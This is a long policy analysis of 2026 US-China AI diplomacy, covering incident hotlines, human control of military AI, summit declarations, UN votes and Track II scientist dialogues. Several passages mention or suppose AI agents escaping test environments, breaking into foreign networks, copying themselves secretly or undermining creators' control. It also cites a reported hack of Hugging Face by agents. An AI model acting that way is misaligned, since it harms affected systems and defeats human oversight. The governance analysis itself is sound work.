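The September texts differ mainly over what to call AI. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), Beijing's spokesperson said that China respected the American wording and that everyone could discuss the matter further and seek consensus as the technology developed. This response left China free to keep using the term "AI".

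The American name's double meaning in Chinese could also cause confusion on the incident channel. An American official who reports an "SI incident" could mean anything from a faulty chatbot to an escaped frontier model, but a Chinese official might think the report is about a superintelligence.

Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence at length, then said they had not spent much time on it. He also said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. No published Chinese text contains such a request, and Beijing had just scorned an American executive's proposal to slow down. Trump may have been describing an argument over the pace of development that neither government disclosed, but he was also telling an American audience how well America was doing.

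Beijing was careful not to treat the dialogue as the start of a two-country regime for AI. On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether the talks would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied that China was willing to continue them but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva. This position suits a government that wants support from developing countries, but it also limits how far Beijing is likely to let the bilateral talks go.

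### Bessent's agenda for November

On 10 November, at a New York dinner for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent gave the fullest public description of what Washington wanted from the talks. He said he expected officials to compare good ways to test advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

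These subjects are more concrete than "risks and benefits". Pre-release testing is a good place to start because officials can compare methods without revealing how a company trained its models. For instance, an American tester could explain how her team checks whether an agent will break out of a closed network, and a Chinese tester could try the same procedure in China, without either of them handing over a model.

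The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to the summary in ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for more cooperation on trade, science and technology, and people-to-people exchanges. The summary attributes the AI proposals to Bessent alone. China did not reject them, but its published account of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later did not mention any of them by name.

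Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP before the summit that Trump believed the United States was ahead in AI, and that this gave him more room to approve talks. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

### Shenzhen and the military claim

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. Jensen Huang had also just resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, after reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, but Bessent said the scandal did not come up at the meeting. According to Global Times, Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI always under human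 control.

The next day Bessent made a much more specific claim on CNBC. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes the agreement in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in any military decision that SI makes
- SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions"
- no major military operation should start without a human being involved

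These are different rules. Suppose a Chinese commander orders a swarm of drones into the Taiwan Strait at dawn, and the drones choose their own targets until noon. The commander has obeyed the third rule, because a human started the operation. He may have broken the second, depending on whether sinking a ship is a major action in itself. He has broken the first unless a person approved each attack.

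All three are broader than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for them is much weaker. Both Lima readouts contain that sentence, but no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included Bessent's agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Trump's remark that he and Xi had not discussed definitions also suggests that they did not reach a detailed agreement. Two leaders can agree on a principle without defining it, but it is harder to see how they could have settled on a limit for "major" military operations without discussing what "major" meant.

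Xi may have agreed to Bessent's version in conversation and then left it out of the published account, perhaps because the Chinese military had not approved it. More likely, Xi repeated his usual statement about human control, and the Americans interpreted it as covering weapons. Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, so he had a reason to describe it favorably. His account is still somewhat credible because he had travelled to Shenzhen for the meeting and Beijing does not appear to have contradicted him.

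Even if both presidents accept the principle, it will mean little until their governments decide what it covers. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the presidents have not explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. The governments would have to decide which operations count as major. They would also have to decide how much a human must do, because a general who has 20 seconds to approve a machine's plan is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

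Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, sees this as the central problem. He told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its opponents. He argued that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war, and he wanted governments to develop these first. The incident dialogue would be well suited to this work if its members included soldiers.

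### The meeting with Putin

Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen on 19 November, where he met Trump and Xi separately and then together. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Putin said at a press conference that the three broadly agreed they should pay attention to some uses of AI in order to prevent security threats.

Putin did not name the uses or describe any commitment, so his remark does not show that Russia has changed its position on any particular limit. It is one leader's summary of a conversation, and does not establish that the three powers' declaration of that day mentions AI. If Russia were now willing to discuss the subject with the other two, that would still be a small change. Sullivan thought Russian opposition had helped delay China's agreement on nuclear weapons and AI in 2024, so China would have one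 less reason to hold back if Russia took part.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Both governments had promised another session of the dialogue for November. The public record does not show that they held one separately from the presidents' meeting.

The strongest evidence for a separate session is a report of 21 November in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It says the two sides had formally confirmed a date of 27 November and that their teams had discussed the agenda, participants and topics online and in person. The report names no official as the source of the date. It also says the two sides agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, which is looser than the November deadline both governments announced.

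Three days later, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. A caption to the article still described the next round as due in November. By 5 December, though, no readout or attendance list for a session on 27 November seemed to have appeared.

The governments' silence suggests that He and Bessent's teams did not hold a second round on AI in the week of 23 November, because these governments do report minor meetings. Their new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry described its work the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI teams may have met quietly, or postponed the session for a few weeks while they prepared for the next summit.

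Alternatively, officials may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the exchange. Bessent had spoken in September of continuing the talks there, and told the dinner in New York that SI would be a major subject for the Americans at the summit. The Korea Times had also guessed in September that the promised exchange meant the presidents' meeting. This explanation fits the wording of both texts and seems the most likely. If so, the "next exchange" consisted of a few sentences between two presidents who did not discuss definitions, and perhaps some talks between their aides that neither side has described.

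### What the incident channel lacks

Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working. Before it can work, they have to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP before Shenzhen whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash.

Suppose a Shenzhen company's coding agent breaks into the network of a water utility in Ohio, copies some files, and stops by itself after 11 minutes. Beijing has nothing to report if an incident means physical damage, but it should call at once if an incident means any agent that gets out of its test environment and enters a foreign system. A low threshold could produce so many warnings that officials would stop taking them seriously, while a high one might delay the first warning until damage had already occurred.

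The two governments may also fear different things. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that AI can endanger political security and cause mass leaks of secrets, according to ETTV America. Chinese officials might therefore want a warning about an American model that spreads damaging rumours about the Communist Party. American officials would probably treat such rumours as free speech, and would not want to create a channel for complaints about them.

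EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the AI line or what would happen after an alert. Treasury officials can reach a cabinet secretary at any hour, but they would need help judging whether an AI agent is still spreading. Cybersecurity specialists could judge that but might lack the authority to tell a foreign government anything. Neither government has explained how the AI line would connect with the military crisis communication that China listed among the September results, although a single incident could easily require both.

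The last gap is in the two sides' obligations to each other. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This would allow a government to warn the other but not require it to. It also leaves out the country under attack, which may be the first to notice the problem. If the Ohio utility found the intruder before the Shenzhen company noticed its agent was missing, Washington would need a right to ask Beijing about it and get an answer within minutes. Berkowitz makes a similar point about the September agreement, which leaves unclear what notice the two sides would give each other.

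A warning might also create obligations for the government that receives it. Beijing would be reluctant to admit that a Chinese agent had escaped if Washington could use the admission to justify sanctions or a counterattack. The two governments could agree that a warning is not an admission of guilt, and that the country giving it will try to stop the agent and share enough technical detail for the other to defend itself. They have announced no such agreement. They could reasonably start with something simpler, such as a list of telephone numbers and a monthly test call, and add rules as they learn what goes wrong.

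### Before Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth in-person meeting of 2026. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) describes tension before the summit. On 30 November, three American government bodies warned companies that they could have their assets seized under new Chinese regulations if they complied with American sanctions or export controls, and that the regulations could restrict some managers' travel into or out of China. The Chinese Commerce Ministry accused Washington of smearing China's business climate and applying double standards.

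The trade truce from Busan expires on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the Miami summit. The US complains that China has not done enough to ease supplies of rare earths to American companies, and China has suspended some of its restrictions on those exports only until January. Bessent and He will therefore have to divide their time between this urgent trade problem and the AI dialogue.

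## Summit declarations and United Nations votes

The United States and China have both endorsed two AI summit declarations. The first, at Bletchley in England in November 2023, warned of catastrophic harm. The second, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not contain the word "risk". At the UN, both governments have accepted general resolutions on AI that passed without a vote, but neither supported a 2025 text asking for human control of the systems that command nuclear weapons.

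None of these texts is binding, so a government gives up very little by signing. A refusal is usually more informative, because a government that rejects a harmless-looking declaration has to explain why.

### Four summits

The table shows which of five powers endorsed the main declaration at each summit. Seoul produced two, one from leaders and one from ministers.

| Summit | US | China | Russia | Britain | India | Loss of control or catastrophic harm in the text |
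|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | "Catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Ministers' text only | "Severe" risks and models that evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Neither |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is still the strongest statement on the worst dangers of AI that the United States and China have both endorsed. In it, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They added that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the dangers hard to predict. But they promised only research and further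 meetings, and left each country free to choose its own rules.

Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into more detail in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They described models that might evade their safeguards, deceive people or copy themselves without human approval. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to develop proposals before the next summit in Paris.

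China signed neither Seoul text. The leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), came from ten countries and the EU, nearly all of them American allies, so China's absence from it matters little. Its absence from the ministers' text matters more, because countries as varied as India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia signed it. China may have disliked the detailed language about control, or the plan to coordinate testing through AI safety institutes, which then belonged mostly to American partners.

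### From safety to opportunity

The summit series began as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley and later became the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

About 60 countries and organisations endorsed the Paris statement. It promotes open models, sustainable development and narrower digital divides. The most specific risk it names is that AI could make information less reliable. The signatories praised the two earlier summits but adopted none of the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose.

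The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi is even vaguer about danger. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "harm". The governments noted only that it remains important to understand AI's "potential security aspects". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations supported it, and the Indian government magazine New India Samachar (2026) later put the number at 91.

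Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the change of subject. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he credited Vance with trying to turn the conversation in Paris from safety to opportunity. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He suspected that the new summit names were mostly cosmetic, because too many international meetings still had an atmosphere of fear.

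Kratsios gives Vance too much credit, since the shift began before Trump returned to office. The Seoul ministers had already put innovation and inclusivity beside safety in May 2024, when Biden was president. The later hosts went further for their own reasons, because France wanted investment and India wanted cheaper access to chips and models. Most of the governments in New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate, so they cared more about getting the technology than about restraining it. Some scholars were glad that safety lost its central place, including the Oxford researchers Tasioulas, Cofone and Green in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*.

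### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, gave the British government's reasons, writing that Britain agreed with much of the Paris declaration but found it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The government had used nearly the same words in February. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the declaration.

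According to the Law Gazette, Washington gave no formal reason for not signing the declaration, and Vance's speech at the summit was the best guide to its thinking. He warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". DW reports that he also told governments not to tie themselves to an "authoritarian master" by buying cheap technology, plainly referring to China, which signed the declaration. Other reports said the US had questioned the declaration's references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI. *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025), published in The Independent, reports Downing Street's denial that the US position had influenced Britain's decision.

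By these accounts, Britain wanted more governance in the text, while the United States wanted less. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that Britain's refusal could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley.

Britain's later conduct makes its stated reasons for not signing in Paris hard to believe. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about governance and says almost nothing about national security. The most obvious difference is that the United States endorsed it too. Britain has made the same choice as Washington at all four summits, and in February 2025 it had good reason to avoid an early quarrel with a new president. It doesn't always side with Washington, though, as the UN votes later in 2025 showed.

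The United States' signature in New Delhi probably means less than its refusal to sign in Paris. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the signature noteworthy after Paris. But on 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, Kratsios told the summit that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. The United States could still endorse the declaration because the text does not attempt to govern anything.

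### What the UN has adopted without a vote

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build their AI skills and infrastructure, with more than 140 co-sponsors. Both passed by consensus, and the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution. The resolutions deal with civilian AI and economic development, and neither mentions extinction or systems that escape control.

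In August 2025 the Assembly agreed, again without a vote, to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews research on AI's opportunities and risks but may not prescribe policy. The dialogue's first two sessions were set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies may consider only civilian uses of AI. This covers loss of control, since private companies build most frontier models, but not accidental escalation between two armies.

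The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting no. American diplomats argued that the UN was overreaching, and a week later in New Delhi, Kratsios cited the Global Dialogue as an example of a forum that spreads fear. The other major powers went ahead without the United States, but the panel will find it harder to get information about the most capable models because the leading AI power rejects it.

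The Security Council has also debated AI, in sessions that Britain called in July 2023, the United States in December 2024 and South Korea in September 2025. At the first session, China's ambassador said that people must be able to stop an AI system at critical moments, while Russia's representative doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. At the third, the United States rejected centralised international control. None of the debates produced a resolution. The Council, unlike the Assembly, can pass resolutions that bind states, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto one.

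### Votes on AI and weapons

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on three resolutions about AI and weapons. The first calls on parties to the convention on inhumane weapons to finish drafting the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiations". The second, from the Netherlands and South Korea, covers military AI in general and set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The third, from Mexico, calls for continued human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including early warning.

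The counts below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), which lists every country that voted no but lists abstaining countries only for the first two resolutions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained on the third. "Not opposed" marks a country that neither voted no nor abstained. Nearly all of these countries voted yes, and the rest did not vote.

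| Nuclear power | Autonomous weapons (164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining) | Military AI (167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining) | Nuclear command (118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain | Not opposed | Not opposed | Against |
| France | Not opposed | Not opposed | Against |
| China | Abstained | Not opposed | Abstained |
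| India | Not opposed | Not opposed | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Not opposed | Not opposed | Abstained |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against | Against |

RSIS points out that every nuclear power voted against the nuclear resolution or abstained. A country could do so and still oppose letting machines launch nuclear weapons. France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), also delivered for the United States and Britain, repeats the three countries' commitment to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which is about as broad as what Mexico asked for. The three objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. They had also signed the 2024 Seoul statement on military AI, which affirmed human control in this area, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible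 AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025).

The complaint about benefits is not just a pretext. Switzerland agreed that the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and Japan abstained partly because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records both explanations. But Switzerland still voted yes, so sharing the complaint did not require a no vote. The three Western nuclear powers may have objected more to countries without nuclear weapons setting terms for how nuclear powers run their arsenals.

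Russia's delegate told the committee, according to a United Nations transcript, that such talks should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons, within wider discussions on strategic stability. He also called the resolution premature because countries had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. That criticism is fair and applies equally to what Trump and Xi have said since. Putin's talk with both leaders in Shenzhen a year later fits Russia's preference for a small group.

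India said people would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. But it also said that AI might improve nuclear command systems and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Israel's delegate explained two other nuclear votes but did not mention this one. North Korea also voted no, and Pakistan abstained.

China's abstention is the most puzzling, because Xi had affirmed human control of nuclear decisions with Biden in Lima a year earlier. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that affirmation. Before the committee vote, China's delegate spoke about a Japanese disarmament text but not Mexico's. The most likely explanation is that the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Mexico's text extends to early warning and communications, where China may want to use AI more freely. By abstaining,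 China could avoid that wider obligation without voting against the developing countries it courts.

The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025. The resolution had changed relatively little between the votes, but the US administration had changed. In *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, Bjertén and Varella (2025) quote the American explanation that letting the UN determine the future of AI would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) connects the switch to Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

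India voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons in committee in 2023, according to the United Nations, but was not among its opponents in 2025. China abstained both times. Russia has voted against the resolution every year. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) calls the resolution's goal unacceptable. Russia would rather discuss the subject in an expert group in Geneva, which works by consensus, so Russia can block anything it opposes.

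Mexico's resolution also put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). But the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no active discussions between the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

### Competing plans for an institution

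China followed Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative with an action plan, which Premier Li Qiang published at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in the city. The organisation's founding members, which do not include the United States, signed up at the same conference a year later. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South. That figure presumably includes the founding members.

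Beijing presents the new organisation as a support for the UN. The cynical view that this gives China both the UN's legitimacy and an institution of its own is partly right. But many of the countries joining want training, computing power and a say in the rules, and no other great power has offered them an organisation to join.

The United States has responded by offering to sell poorer countries its technology. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that governance of AI "must be local", and that real independence means owning and using the best available systems. He announced help with financing for poorer countries that buy American chips and models, a programme to bring their companies into American projects, and a branch of the Peace Corps to provide technical volunteers. He also promised industry-led work on standards for AI agents.

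Both countries are therefore competing to give other governments more access to AI, but neither is offering them a say in how the United States or China builds it. Each also accuses the other of wanting to write the world's rules. Asia Times quotes a Chinese columnist, Chen Xia, who thinks Washington is using the bilateral talks to impose rules that would keep other nations permanently behind. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's speech, in which he rejects global rules altogether.

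Britain's proposal is the only one of the three that deals mainly with danger. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States, China, Russia, India, France and the EU all belong to it and it is much smaller than the General Assembly. But it works by consensus, so any member could have a sentence removed.

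Agreement on human oversight should be easy, since Xi has called for human control for years and Bessent now says that Trump agrees with him on it for military operations. Agreement on disclosure and independent checks will be much harder. If a Chinese laboratory found that its newest model had been hiding copies of itself on the company's servers, a serious disclosure rule would require Beijing to tell 18 other countries, including the United States, about a failure that also reveals what the model can do. Washington would have the same worry about its own companies, and it has already told the UN that it will not accept centralised control. The compact might well end up with a strong sentence on human control and only an invitation to share information voluntarily.

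### Wide forums and narrow ones

Critics argue that wide forums water down the hard questions. The summits fit this criticism, since the list of endorsers roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while the dangers dropped out of the text. The nuclear resolution fits it too. Egypt complained that Mexico had given up a considerable part of its ambition in order to win over the nuclear powers, who then "elected to turn their back" anyway.

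Bletchley was a wide forum, yet it produced the strongest language on catastrophe that the United States and China have both accepted. Even the weakened nuclear resolution covers more than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on by themselves in Lima. Much depends on how a forum makes decisions. One reluctant government can strike out any sentence if everyone must consent, whereas a majority can keep the sentence, but the countries it is aimed at then vote against it.

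A small forum doesn't produce a stronger text when neither party wants one. The texts that Washington and Beijing published in September 2026 leave out loss of control and catastrophic harm, though only two governments had to agree on them. The content seems to depend less on the number of countries negotiating than on what these two are willing to put in writing.

The opposite complaint is that two-power deals lack legitimacy and leave everyone else unprotected. Kratsios unintentionally supported this view when he said that more than three-quarters of the billion people using America's leading AI platforms live outside the United States. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and shut down hospital computers in Jakarta, Washington might warn Beijing through the bilateral incident channel as announced, but nobody would be required to notify Indonesia. Fortune reported that many people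 at the New Delhi summit hoped middle powers could find a way to shape AI themselves. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News that it is good for the world if AI is not just seen as a race between the United States and China.

The point about protection seems stronger to me than the one about legitimacy, at least for modest agreements, and a test can distinguish between them.

The United States and China hardly need to ask other countries before promising only to restrain themselves, since other countries lose nothing by it. But if the two decide who else may build or download powerful models, the people bound by those rules have good reason to object, because they had no part in making them.

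Two governments would also struggle to enforce such rules alone. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and Asia Times reports that Washington has relied on restricting the company's sales to hold China back. Any limit that depends on controlling chips would need cooperation from the Netherlands and Taiwan, and probably from South Korea and Japan.

Limits on frontier models are best left to the United States and China first, because they would lose the most from such limits and either could wreck a wider agreement. Warnings about incidents could be shared more widely. Once the two countries have agreed on what to report, they could send other governments a shorter version, with enough detail to defend a hospital network but not enough to copy the model. Britain could ask for that in Manchester without asking either country to slow down.

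## Unofficial meetings of scientists and former officials

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on much more in unofficial meetings than their governments have in official ones. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, a limit that neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced. Some participants believe that meetings like these led to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but little public evidence supports this.

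### How an unofficial dialogue works

Usually an institution in each country convenes these meetings and picks its own delegation. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held such meetings on AI and national security since October 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the meetings, and the delegations met in neutral countries.

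The talks are normally off the record, so nobody may quote what a participant said. A retired Chinese general could tell a retired American one that he distrusts his own country's missile-warning software without the press reporting it. Some groups publish who attended and what they could all accept, but not what they argued about. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), for example, came out of four days of private discussion in Beijing and names the members of both delegations.

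R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments might want unofficial meetings because people outside government can develop ideas through work that officials rarely have time for, such as a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of one question. Each government can then take up an idea or deny any connection with it.

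Participants pass on their results by publishing them, briefing officials in person or sending a ministry a private proposal. In Track 1.5 talks, some of the officials take part and hear the results directly. The China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, which began in 2023, includes Chinese local authorities, according to MLex.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The most ambitious statements on extreme risks come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first dialogue in England just before the Bletchley summit. The series follows the model of the Pugwash conferences of Cold War scientists, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories below are listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

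| Meeting | Signatories | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19, including Bengio, Yao and Russell | Register powerful models, have outsiders audit them, shut down any that cross a red line, and spend a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24, including Geoffrey Hinton and the head of the Chinese company Zhipu | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland | International bodies for AI emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and money for research on safety and verification |
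| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32, including Hinton, Yao and Fu Ying | Safety tests and monitoring before and after release, verifiable red lines with an international body to coordinate them, and systems that are safe by design |

The Beijing red lines are the most specific of these demands. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and a report by Silicon UK give their wording, which amounts to the following:

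- No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes building a new system of similar or greater ability.
- No system should unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
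- No system should be able to mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines.

Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are open to interpretation. Whether OpenAI's agents crossed the fourth line when they hacked Hugging Face, for example, depends on how much damage counts as serious. The first line also prohibits less than it seems to, because a company could let AI design, code and train its next model as long as a person approved the work and helped with it. That would allow much of the recursive self-improvement that now worries Dario Amodei.

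On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described the officials' presence as tacit official endorsement. Their presence suggests that Beijing did not object to the subject. But IDAIS does not name the officials, and their enthusiasm at a private meeting did not create a rule that Chinese companies must obey.

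In Shanghai the scientists moved from future dangers to present ones, warning in their statement that some existing systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Hinton and other guests of the World AI Conference also met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary, on 24 July, according to TMTPost. The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026 but do not seem to have published a statement from it.

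### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has focused on narrower security problems. Its delegations had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026). Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), writes that unofficial talks between the two countries have covered loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures.

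The dialogue has also produced three reports on terminology. Colin Kahl, one of the American participants, told China Daily that a glossary published in August 2024 gave experts a common framework for discussing AI. Dong Ting of Tsinghua thought it was most useful for showing why each side defines a concept differently, because that reveals where they disagree about the risks. The two governments now use "human control" and "incident" loosely, so this work on terminology may be the most useful thing the dialogue has done.

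In early 2026, members of both delegations published essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. Chan proposed in *AI risks from non-state actors* that the two countries agree on safety guidelines for models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up AI hotlines. Common guidelines would stop a group from choosing whichever country's models had weaker safeguards. A hotline would help if, for example, a criminal gang attacked a Chinese bank and made the attack appear to come from Virginia.

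The replies show that the delegates were far from a joint plan. Qi Haotian wanted to start with small steps, such as each country separately adopting safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and warned against restrictions that would widen the technology gap with poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng argued that two countries could not contain a technology that spreads so easily, and wanted to bring in the UN. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings pointed out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes some weapons easier to control. He doubted that Chan's measures would be enough while the great powers were deploying advanced technologies against each other.

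### Company staff and the Singapore Consensus

In July and October 2023, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese institutions in Geneva. The US and Chinese governments knew about the meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, citing the Financial Times. The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024) names the convener as the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mostly in the Middle East. Its founder said the main aim was to underscore the risks and opportunities of AI models shared across the world.

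DailyAI reports that the major Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and that Google DeepMind only received a briefing. The American developers were therefore talking mostly to Chinese academics, who could explain Chinese thinking but not change how Chinese companies trained their models.

The Singapore government has attracted more companies to its meetings of AI safety experts because it asks less of them. The meetings took place in April 2025 and May 2026, and each produced a list of research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, all acting in a personal capacity. They want safety tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested, and ways for people to check oversight that companies have delegated to other AI systems. They also want methods of removing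 dangerous knowledge from freely downloadable models so that nobody can easily train it back in.

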